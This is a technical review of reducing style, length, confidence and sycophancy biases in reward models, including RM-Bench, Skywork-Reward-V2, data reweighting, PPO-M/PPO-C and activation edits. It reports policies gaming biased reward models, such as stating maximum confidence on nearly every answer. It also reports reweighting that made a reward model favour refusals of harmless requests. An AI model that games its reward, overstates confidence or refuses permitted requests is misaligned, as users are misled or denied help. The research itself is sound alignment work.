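Counterfactual pairs and ties add new comparisons to the training data. A developer can also work with the comparisons already collected by discarding misleading pairs, correcting wrong labels or giving some pairs more weight. The length balancing that Singhal and colleagues tried was a crude version of this.

Later attempts were more selective. Skywork AI, the company behind the Skywork collection, had people and language models check tens of millions of pairs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet kept nearly all of the Skywork collection and calculated a separate weight for each pair. Both teams measured style bias with the RM-Bench benchmark.

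### What RM-Bench measures

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For chat, the researchers got it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For code and mathematics, they sampled repeatedly until one answer passed an automatic check and another failed. A refusal is the right answer to safety prompts that make harmful requests, and the wrong answer to those that only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

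Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, three in each of these splits:

| Split | Style of the two answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The right answer is longer or more formatted | Detailed right answer, short wrong answer |
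| Normal | The styles match | Both answers short |
| Hard | The wrong answer is longer or more formatted | Short right answer, formatted wrong answer |

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a sentence that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

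A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three splits. A model that favours long or formatted answers is more accurate on Easy than on Hard, and one that penalizes them is less accurate on Easy. If a model could detect only style, its Easy and Hard accuracies would add up to 100 per cent. RM-Bench in effect applies the correctness standard. Of the nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024, the best overall scored 46.6 per cent on Hard.

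The gap between Easy and Hard also depends on how well the model judges content. Suppose right answers' lead over wrong ones, scored on content alone, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the richer style adds 0.7 points. A model with 72 per cent accuracy on Normal would score 90 on Easy and 45 on Hard. If it got better at spotting errors and reached 95 per cent on Normal, the same bonus would give 99 on Easy and 83 on Hard. The gap would shrink from 45 points to 16, but the bonus would still decide every comparison between equally good answers, and a policy could still exploit it.

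### Checking 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People and language models shared the first stage of checking, which covered about a million pairs. Language models wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, whether it had an objective answer and what a good answer needed. Annotators used these notes to judge a subset of the pairs. They could look up facts and have a chatbot run code, but had to make the final decision themselves.

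The team then trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the pairs that people had checked. For each mistake the reward model made, the team retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. Language models labelled these, guided by human-labelled examples in their prompts. The team ran this cycle of training, testing and labelling eight times.

The second stage was automated. The team trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to screen the remaining millions of pairs. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with that model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges.

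Fewer than 20 annotators did the small human share of the work over about nine months. The paper reports a total of under 500,000 pairs, though its stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week would give only about 100,000. In a test of the first cycle, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

In a separate comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while labels from those with the notes and tools improved it by 3.2. The procedure doesn't target style directly, but annotators who have checked the facts have less reason to judge an answer by its appearance. The team also noticed in early experiments that reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn spurious features such as text format. This is the expected result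 of leakage, because contradictory labels make quality harder to learn, so style has more influence on the score.

The new reward models did much better on RM-Bench than the company's earlier ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| V2, 0.6 billion (Qwen3) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| V2, 8 billion (Qwen3) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
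| V2, 8 billion (Llama 3.1) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, with relabelled discards added | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

For the last row, the team reversed the labels on discarded pairs and returned those pairs to the training data. In a sample of reversed pairs, people agreed with the new label 92 per cent of the time.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the curated data made the reward models less biased. The gap between Easy and Hard fell from 46.8 points in the first-generation model to 10.5 in the Llama-based one. But accuracy on Normal also rose by 23 points, which in the bell-curve example would have cut the gap to about 16 by itself. Most of the narrowing may therefore come from better judgement of content, and the rest from a smaller style bonus.

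Results on another benchmark suggest that curation didn't weaken the models' preferences among equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one right answer out of four, mostly on prompts that no earlier benchmark had used. One part uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strong preferences among the correct ones. The Llama-based model scored nearly nine points higher than the first-generation model overall, but about the same on this part (81.2 against 81.8). The correct answers differ in content rather than style, so this is only indirect evidence about style bias. Fein and colleagues later audited five reward models, including some from the V2 series, and found that problems with length,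 sycophancy and overconfidence persisted.

The team also trained policies, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based V2 reward model (the version without relabelled discards) averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, against 34.4 for the one trained on the first-generation 27-billion-parameter reward model. The better reward model evidently produced a better policy, but these scores don't show whether the policy's answers were less padded.

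### One weight for every pair

Checking labels takes months of human work and offers no direct way to specify which bias to remove. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) proposed a method that calculates how to reweight training data to produce a desired change in a model's behaviour. They had tested it only on small models, including one trained to decide whether brackets balance. Wang and colleagues then applied it to the nine-billion-parameter reward model described earlier, which is based on Google's Gemma 2. They used 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection, after removing about 2,500 in which truncation had made the two answers identical.

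They first trained an ordinary reward model and then estimated how each training pair affected its loss on each RM-Bench split. Retraining the model once per pair would have been far too expensive. Instead, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model, favouring copies that still fitted the training data, and recorded how the losses varied together. For a given training pair and split,

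effect = −covariance(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

If the copies that do unusually well on a pair also tend to do well on Hard, the effect is negative, so giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard. Wang and colleagues call this quantity a susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to an outside force.

Next they set a target for the three losses: up by 2 on Easy, down by 1 on Normal and down by 2 on Hard, in relative units. Raising the loss on Easy is deliberate, because a biased model does well there partly for the wrong reason. Three conditions can't determine 74,508 weights, so the method takes the solution with the smallest total squared change in the weights. The result is

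weight = 1 + α × (*a* × effect on Easy + *b* × effect on Normal + *c* × effect on Hard)

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the same for every pair. They depend on the target and on how a pair's effects on the three splits are related. The constant α sets the strength of the change, and the team chose 250 after trying several values. A pair with a weight of 2 counts twice as much as before, and one with a weight of 0 has no influence.

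About 5.3 per cent of the pairs, nearly 4,000, received negative weights. The team swapped the chosen and rejected answers in these pairs and made the weights positive. This only roughly approximates a negative weight. If the model already scores the chosen answer two points higher, a weight of −1 would push the scores together with a force of 0.12, while the swapped pair pushes them together with a force of 0.88. The formula is also reliable only for small changes, and these weights typically moved by about half their original value. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the calculation as giving the direction of the change, not its exact size.

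Finally, they trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs. The table gives averages over five training runs and includes a finer target that sets separate goals for each domain.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Weighted, three-part target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
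| Weighted, fifteen-part target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the three-part target, the gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17, while accuracy on Normal barely changed. In the bell-curve example, this is equivalent to the average style bonus falling from about 0.67 standard deviations to 0.23. Skywork's curation mainly improved the judgement of content, but here the narrowing must come from a smaller net bonus. The gain of 14.2 points on Hard also compares well with the 10.3 points that *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gained at best in its main tests by editing finished reward models.

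The weights do more than penalise length. Pairs whose chosen answer was much longer tended to lose weight, but the correlation was only −0.23. Reweighting by length difference alone, on a matching scale, lowered accuracy to 46.3 per cent on Easy, raised it to 72.0 per cent on Hard, and reduced the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. That comparison used a single run, and the length penalty was untuned, so a gentler penalty might have done better.

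Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, so reusing the weights for other models would save considerable computation. The team reused them to train reward models based on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 27B. Accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points, respectively, but scores on RewardBench 2 fell by 3.2 and 2.2 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain on Hard was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can work much less well when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so a developer training a Llama policy would probably have to calculate new weights.

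### The same weights reversed the bias on some prompts

The averages conceal large differences between domains. Each cell below gives accuracy on Easy and then on Hard, in per cent.

| Domain | Unweighted | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 65.9 | 88.5 / 42.0 |
| Code | 73.0 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 29.4 | 70.9 / 31.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 35.2 | 71.5 / 44.1 |
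| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 97.7 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 89.1 | 94.6 / 84.7 |

The three-part target probably did not make the model indifferent to style on Chat, even though the Easy and Hard scores are almost equal. Both are well below the 74.3 per cent on Normal, whereas an indifferent model would score the same on all three. Most likely, the model still favoured the richer style on some prompts and penalized it to roughly the same extent on others.

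Results on code hardly changed. Accuracy on Normal was about 52 per cent before and after, and the Easy and Hard accuracies add up to little more than 100, so the reward model was judging code almost entirely by style. The styles also differ less in length for code, where the short versions average about 500 tokens and the formatted ones about 660, than for chat, where the averages are 40 and more than 400. The three-part weights mostly responded to length. Among pairs of similar length, their correlation with lists and headings nearly vanished, so they may have done little to reduce a preference for formatted code.

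On safety prompts that should be answered, reweighting reversed the bias. The reward model scored a detailed, helpful answer above a short refusal 96.3 per cent of the time before reweighting and 52.2 per cent after. It more often scored a short helpful answer above a long refusal. When the styles matched, accuracy also fell, from 92.2 to 75.4 per cent. A policy trained on this reward model would be rewarded more often for refusing harmless requests.

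Wang and colleagues were suspicious of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. In one pair, the prompt asks for a story in which the characters smother a campfire, and the rejected answer declines to describe it. They searched for stock refusal phrases and found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27 per cent of them had their labels swapped. Training on the swapped pairs taught the reward model that the refusal was better.

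Length explains only about 60 per cent of this drop, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from prompts in the safety dataset WildGuard that sound harmful but aren't.

To test the explanation, the team reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and trained again. The drop on Easy for safety prompts that deserve an answer shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard rose slightly, to 14.6 points. This is good evidence that fewer than 3 per cent of the training pairs caused most of the damage. Some of the reversal remained, with accuracy still lower on Easy (83.0 per cent) than on Hard (92.8 per cent).

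The fifteen-part target specifies a higher loss on Easy, a lower loss on Hard and no change on Normal in each of the five domains. Because safety prompts now have their own goals, the solution can't so easily improve results on chat by worsening them on safety prompts. The short refusals received about the same weights as other pairs, and the correlation between weight and length almost disappeared. The reversal on safety prompts disappeared too, but most of the original bias on chat remained, and the model's RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points.

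The finer target also required a larger change to the data, with 18.1 per cent of the labels swapped. The method reduced the weight of many pairs from one source, Magpie Ultra, that look reasonable and generally help the model. In these pairs, a chatbot wrote the chosen answer and a language model without chat training wrote the rejected one, often leaving stray formatting markers in it. Training on them improved Easy more than Hard, so the method treated them as a source of bias. Pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias, gained weight on average, which at least shows that the method can identify useful corrective data without labels marking it.

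### Grading with the benchmark that set the target

The team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. The reward model never trained on RM-Bench's answers, so it couldn't memorize them, but the team chose the weights to change the losses on the same prompts used for grading. They also tried several targets and strengths and used RM-Bench to choose among them. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to these 1,327 prompts and to GPT-4o's way of writing short and long answers.

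RewardBench 2 is a better check because its prompts and answers weren't used to calculate the weights, though it isn't fully independent, since Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their targets. The fifteen-part target raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3, as would happen if the more detailed target fitted RM-Bench too closely. A three-part target gained 9.2 points on Hard with almost no loss on RewardBench 2, so it may be the better choice. Calculating the weights from half of the RM-Bench prompts and grading on the other half would show how much of the gain carries over to new prompts, but testing other writing styles would require different data.

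Wang and colleagues trained no policy, so it is also unknown whether the weights would make a chatbot's answers less padded. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with policies trained on them and found only a moderate correlation, 0.55, between RM-Bench scores and the policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks. By their test, chance would produce a correlation that strong about 7 per cent of the time. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy on chat produced policies that depended less on length and formatting for their benchmark scores, but this finding also rests on four models. Wang and colleagues suggest defining future targets by the trained policy's behaviour. A test of this kind for the three-part weights would need to count refusals of harmless requests as well as measure the length of answers.

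## Confident wording: training the reward model to score confidence by correctness

The corrections described so far mostly try to reduce a style's weight in the score to a fixed level, either zero or whatever matches human taste. Neither level suits stated confidence, because "I'm 90 per cent sure" makes a right answer more useful and a wrong one more harmful. A reward model should therefore add points for confidence when the answer is right and subtract them when it is wrong. A reward model that ignored confidence would not reward a policy for expressing doubt.

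In 2024 Leng and colleagues measured how far reward models were from scoring confidence by correctness. They added an instruction to each RewardBench prompt asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then attached random high ratings (7 to 10) or low ratings (0 to 3) to the good and bad answers. ArmoRM, an open reward model, preferred the high rating on 97 per cent of the good answers and 87 per cent of the bad ones. Without ratings, it chose the good answer over the bad one 92 per cent of the time. When the good answer had a low rating and the bad one a high rating, this fell to 41 per cent.

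The bias was weaker in a DPO-trained model, which can also score answers and preferred the high rating only about 60 per cent of the time. It was also weaker in all the reward models when the prompt didn't include a request for a rating.

### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. PPO-M corrects the reward model before the policy trains on it with PPO. Each preference pair yields two comparisons, one between copies of the chosen answer with high and low ratings, and one between copies of the rejected answer. The loss is

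−log sigmoid(score of chosen, high − score of chosen, low) − log sigmoid(score of rejected, low − score of rejected, high)

The first term rewards high confidence on the better answer, and the second rewards low confidence on the worse one.

Let *m* be the number of points that a high rating adds compared with a low one. If *m* is the same for every answer, the two terms pull in opposite directions and the loss is lowest at *m* = 0, just as with ties. The reward model can do better only by making *m* depend on the answer. If an answer's content suggests a probability *p* that it was the chosen one, the best value is

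*m* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

This is +1.39 when *p* is 80 per cent, zero at 50 per cent and −1.39 at 20 per cent. A reward model that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones therefore learns to ignore confidence, which is better than always rewarding it.

The weakness is that the chosen answer may be wrong. The loss rewards confidence in the better of two wrong answers, and doubt about a correct answer when both are right. Leng and colleagues noticed the second problem in mathematics data, where two answers often reach the same solution by different routes. Where the data included quality scores, they therefore kept only pairs with a wide gap between the scores. They took about 2,500 pairs from each of 12 public datasets.

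The table shows how this changed a reward model based on Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the high rating on a good answer | 97.5% | 64.2% |
| Prefers the high rating on a bad answer | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Prefers the good answer, no ratings | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Prefers the good answer rated low to the bad answer rated high | 48.3% | 69.1% |

Averaged over good and bad answers, the preference for high confidence ratings fell from 96 to 51 per cent. That almost perfectly meets the neutrality standard, as would a reward model insensitive to confidence. The ideal is 100 per cent on good answers and zero on bad ones. The gap between good and bad answers grew from 3 points to 26, so the training removed most of the bonus for confidence regardless of quality but only partly tied confidence to quality.

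### PPO-C: adjusting the score during policy training

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the rating from the policy's answer, scores the remaining text, and then computes

reward = score + *w* × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, *w* is 2, and the running average follows the scores of recent answers. If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 2.0 receives a reward of 2.8 with a confidence rating of 9 but 1.4 with a rating of 2. An answer that scores zero receives −0.8 with a rating of 9 and 0.6 with a rating of 2.

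This rule has two problems. First, it compares each score with an average over many prompts, although a reward model's scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A wrong answer can therefore count as good if its prompt usually draws high scores. Second, the rule never favours a moderate rating. The reward is linear in confidence, so a policy gets the most reward by saying 10 whenever it expects an above-average score and 0 whenever it doesn't, however unsure it is. PPO-M is similarly crude because it never compares a rating of 7 with a rating of 10.

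### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of whether stated confidence matches accuracy is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (group's share of answers) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 60 right, which is 75 per cent. It gives another 20 with 50 per cent confidence and gets 8 right, which is 40 per cent. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so it is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14.

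This model got 68 of its 100 answers right. If it had rated every answer at 68 per cent confidence, its ECE would have been zero, but the ratings would have been useless for spotting wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher rating than a randomly picked wrong one, with equal ratings counting as half. AUROC is 0.63 for the original ratings and 0.5, the level of chance, for the constant ratings.

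### What the two remedies achieved

Leng and colleagues trained policies based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six question sets covering school mathematics, science, common sense, popular misconceptions, counting objects and professional knowledge. The table averages the Llama results over the six sets, with the model reasoning step by step before answering.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
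|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 0.57 | 58.3% |
| PPO, no ratings requested in training | 0.30 | 0.58 | 64.4% |
| PPO, ratings requested in training | 0.35 | 0.54 | 63.9% |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 0.57 | 66.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 0.58 | 65.8% |

Ordinary PPO didn't raise the average ECE, partly because accuracy improved. Calibration worsened when some training prompts asked for confidence ratings, because the policy could then exploit the reward model's bias toward high ones. On the counting questions, that policy was right 66.3 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.337. These two figures add up to exactly 1, and its AUROC was 0.5, so it must have rated practically every answer 10.

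Both remedies clearly lowered the ECE compared with that policy, but some of the improvement came from better answers rather than better ratings. On the counting questions, PPO-M cut the ECE by about five points, about four of them from higher accuracy. The average AUROC only returned to its level before ratings entered the training. On the set about popular misconceptions, the ordinary PPO policy most often gave a rating of 10 and the PPO-M policy most often gave 9. That change lowers the ECE but does not help a reader tell which answers to doubt. Mistral did somewhat better, with AUROC rising from 0.55 to 0.60 under both remedies.

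General quality fell only slightly. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical requests, the Llama policy scored 14.6 with ordinary PPO, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C. A weaker adjustment in PPO-C (*w* = 0.5) recovered the roughly one-point loss but lost most of the improvement in ECE. Combining PPO-M and PPO-C didn't improve on using them separately.

The ratings became more informative when Leng and colleagues added the two PPO-M terms to DPO. For Mistral, again reasoning step by step, the average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66 and the ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without ratings, reached an AUROC of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.24, so more than half of the fall in ECE came from the extra data.

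### Replacing the reward model's opinion with an answer key

Both remedies depend on a reward model's opinion of which answers are good. Much of the later work uses questions with known answers instead. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a policy with

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in forecasting. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, claiming 60 per cent confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming 100 per cent earns 0.20. Unlike PPO-C, this reward makes a moderate rating the best choice when the policy is moderately sure.

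The policy also has no incentive to choose an answer that is certain to be wrong just so that it can accurately report zero confidence. When its stated confidence matches the probability *p* that the answer is right, the answer earns *p*² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right always earn more. This isn't true of the logarithmic penalty, another standard choice. Under that penalty, an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, rated at 30 per cent confidence, would earn −0.31 on average, less than the zero earned by a certainly wrong answer rated at zero confidence.

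On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a policy trained for correctness alone had an accuracy of 63.0 per cent, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. It evidently claimed complete confidence every time, although its reward did not depend on confidence. Overconfidence therefore has causes other than a biased reward model. The policy trained with the Brier term had an accuracy of 62.1 per cent, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained for correctness alone.

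The method may not work as well on models that are already very confident before training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied it to Qwen3-8B and found that ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. Before training, the model gave fewer than 5 per cent of its answers a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a policy tries, so the model had few chances to learn that low confidence could be rewarded. After training, its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

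To solve this, they first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60 per cent of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each target, but learns to imitate the reasoning only in the right answers. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved both ECE and AUROC for all five methods they tried.

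The choice of penalty matters too, because a policy rarely gives exactly the ideal rating. The Brier term penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points as much as understating it by 20. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a family of rewards that are also highest at the ideal rating but penalize overstatement less. Such a reward would give a policy less incentive to correct its overconfidence.

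Only some tasks have an answer key. *LoVeC* (2025) extends the approach to long factual answers by rewarding stated confidence that matches factual accuracy, but training on advice and opinion still depends on a reward model's scores.

### Do numbers stand in for confident prose?

Most chatbot answers express confidence through wording rather than a numerical rating, often just by leaving out any sign of doubt. Readers take a plain statement as a claim of high confidence. In an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on plain answers such as "The answer is (A)" as often as on emphatically confident ones, nearly 90 per cent of the time. When an answer expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time.

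Neither of the 2024 remedies corrects a preference for assertive wording. In PPO-M, the two copies of an answer differ only in the confidence number at the end, so comparing them provides no information about wording. PPO-C removes the number and scores the prose with the original reward model, so the score still includes any bonus that model gives for assertive wording. A policy could therefore learn to write "Confidence: 4" after a paragraph that expresses no doubt.

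A more recent audit suggests that the two preferences are at least partly separate. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", because some models favoured particular numbers. They checked whether the label a reward model preferred on a correct answer correlated with its ability to distinguish that answer from wrong ones. The correlation ranged from zero to 0.35. In a separate test, all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging also lowered the scores of correct answers. This was true even of the model with the highest correlation on labels, so a good result with labels doesn't guarantee that a reward model treats hedged prose fairly.

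The direction of the bias is also less consistent in prose. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every language model it tested as a judge, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. But *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the reverse in GPT-4V's ratings of answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges. Some of these hedges may not express doubt, since "suggests" and "appears to be" are also ordinary ways to interpret a picture. Even so, a developer who assumed that every reward model penalizes hedging could make a bias toward hedging worse.

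One way to express confidence in words is to obtain a reliable number first and then translate it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches confidence levels to hedging phrases, using surveys of what people take 35 common expressions to mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats each phrase as covering a range of confidence and rewrites the answer to fit. Models need this help because they generally don't keep the meanings of individual hedging words distinct, according to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

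Translation won't last, however, if the policy then trains on a reward model that penalizes hedges. Correcting another bias could also undo it if, as *Reward Bias Substitution* argues, weakening one bias can redirect a policy towards another. The reward model itself would need to train on pairs that word the same answer differently, with the plain version preferred when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. This is PPO-M with sentences in place of numbers. It would work best on questions with an answer key, where the label can depend on whether the answer is correct.

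## Editing finished reward models, and an audit that found length penalised

Developers often download a finished reward model instead of training their own. Its makers may already have corrected the training data for style biases, so developers need to know which biases remain and how to remove them without more training. Fein and colleagues audited five open reward models and tried to repair them by editing their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce a score.

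Three of the models belong to Skywork's V2 series, and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

### Right answers that lost because they were long

For the length test, a small Llama model wrote three kinds of solution to school mathematics problems: concise and correct (171 words on average), padded and correct (477), and wrong (184). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

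| Reward model | Right solution concise | Right solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2, 0.6 billion (Qwen3) | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion (Qwen3) | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion (Llama 3.1) | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Ai2, 8 billion (Llama 3.1) | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of about the same length, so its 83.7 per cent reflects a preference for length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Padding lowered the Ai2 model's accuracy by 25 points, so it often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

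Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the newer models with versions trained on uncurated data.

When the team had the newer models score 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended requests, the three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers. The same reward model can therefore penalise padding in mathematics and favour length in chat, which is a problem for any correction that treats length bias as a single quantity.

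### Hedging, agreement and familiar styles

The audit also measured how much the models penalised hedging. On multiple-choice questions from four collections, hedging only the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9 points for the older model to 31 for the smallest Skywork model.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a reward model already answered correctly and added a sentence to the user's message suggesting a wrong answer. The models chose the user's answer on 24 to 63 per cent of these questions. The older model had the highest figure, but this may not reflect much sycophancy. When the suggestion was right, that model chose it only 60 per cent of the time, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly without help. Almost any change to the prompt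 might have changed its choices. The Ai2 model is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it accepted 99.6 per cent of right suggestions and 58 per cent of wrong ones.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 chatbot answers, they calculated how probable the answer was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated this figure with the reward. Across ten language models, the average correlation was only about 0.1 in either direction. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

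This may be a preference for a familiar style, or text that a fairly capable model finds probable may be better than text typical of an older model. The researchers acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate here.

### Subtracting the trend

The simplest repair adjusts the reward model's scores without changing the model. Huang and colleagues subtract from each answer's score the score expected for its length. They estimate the expected score by fitting a straight line through answers of similar length, giving the nearest ones the most weight and outliers very little. Suppose the expected score is 2.2 at 2,000 characters and 1.0 at 500. A 2,000-character answer that scored 2.5 is left with 0.3 points and a 500-character answer that scored 1.6 is left with 0.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

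Across 33 reward models, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A common alternative, subtracting 0.001 points per character, reduced it only to 0.21. Reward models score on different scales, so a fixed penalty is too weak for some and too strong for others. Applying both corrections raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average. When the team used trend-corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, the policies' length-adjusted win rates rose by about 7 to 9.5 points compared with uncorrected scores.

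However, the method can also reverse a bias. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, applied it to two reward models and tested them on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, trend subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
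| FsfairX, trend subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

Style almost stopped affecting GRM's scores, while FsfairX went from favouring the richer style to penalising it. FsfairX's overall accuracy was 71.3 per cent both before and after, so the average does not show the reversal.

One likely cause is that the trend combines answers to different prompts, although a reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt. Suppose requests for essays get long answers that all score about 3, and factual questions get short answers that all score about 1. Length doesn't affect scores within either group, but the fitted trend still rises with length. Subtracting this trend penalises the longer answer to every prompt.

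Fein and colleagues found this pattern when they tested the method on 512 open-ended prompts with 64 answers each. With all the answers pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The second result is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same prompt.

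### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues' own method removes the model's internal representation of length. They use the activations in the last layer, just before the model computes the score. These form a long list of numbers, *h*. The team averages *h* over padded solutions and over concise ones, takes the difference, and rescales it to have length 1. The result, *p*, is the direction in which padding typically moves the activations. The edit is

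*h*′ = *h* − α(*p*·*h*)*p*

The product *p*·*h* measures how far an answer lies along that direction, and α sets how much of this to remove. At α = 1 the edit removes all of it.

Suppose a reward model has only two activations, and its score is the first plus half the second. Padding moves the activations by (0.6, 0.8). This vector already has length 1, so it is *p*.

| Answer | Activations | Score before | Score after |
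|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | (3.0, 1.0) | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Right, padded | (3.6, 1.8) | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, padded | (2.6, 2.8) | 4.0 | 0.2 |

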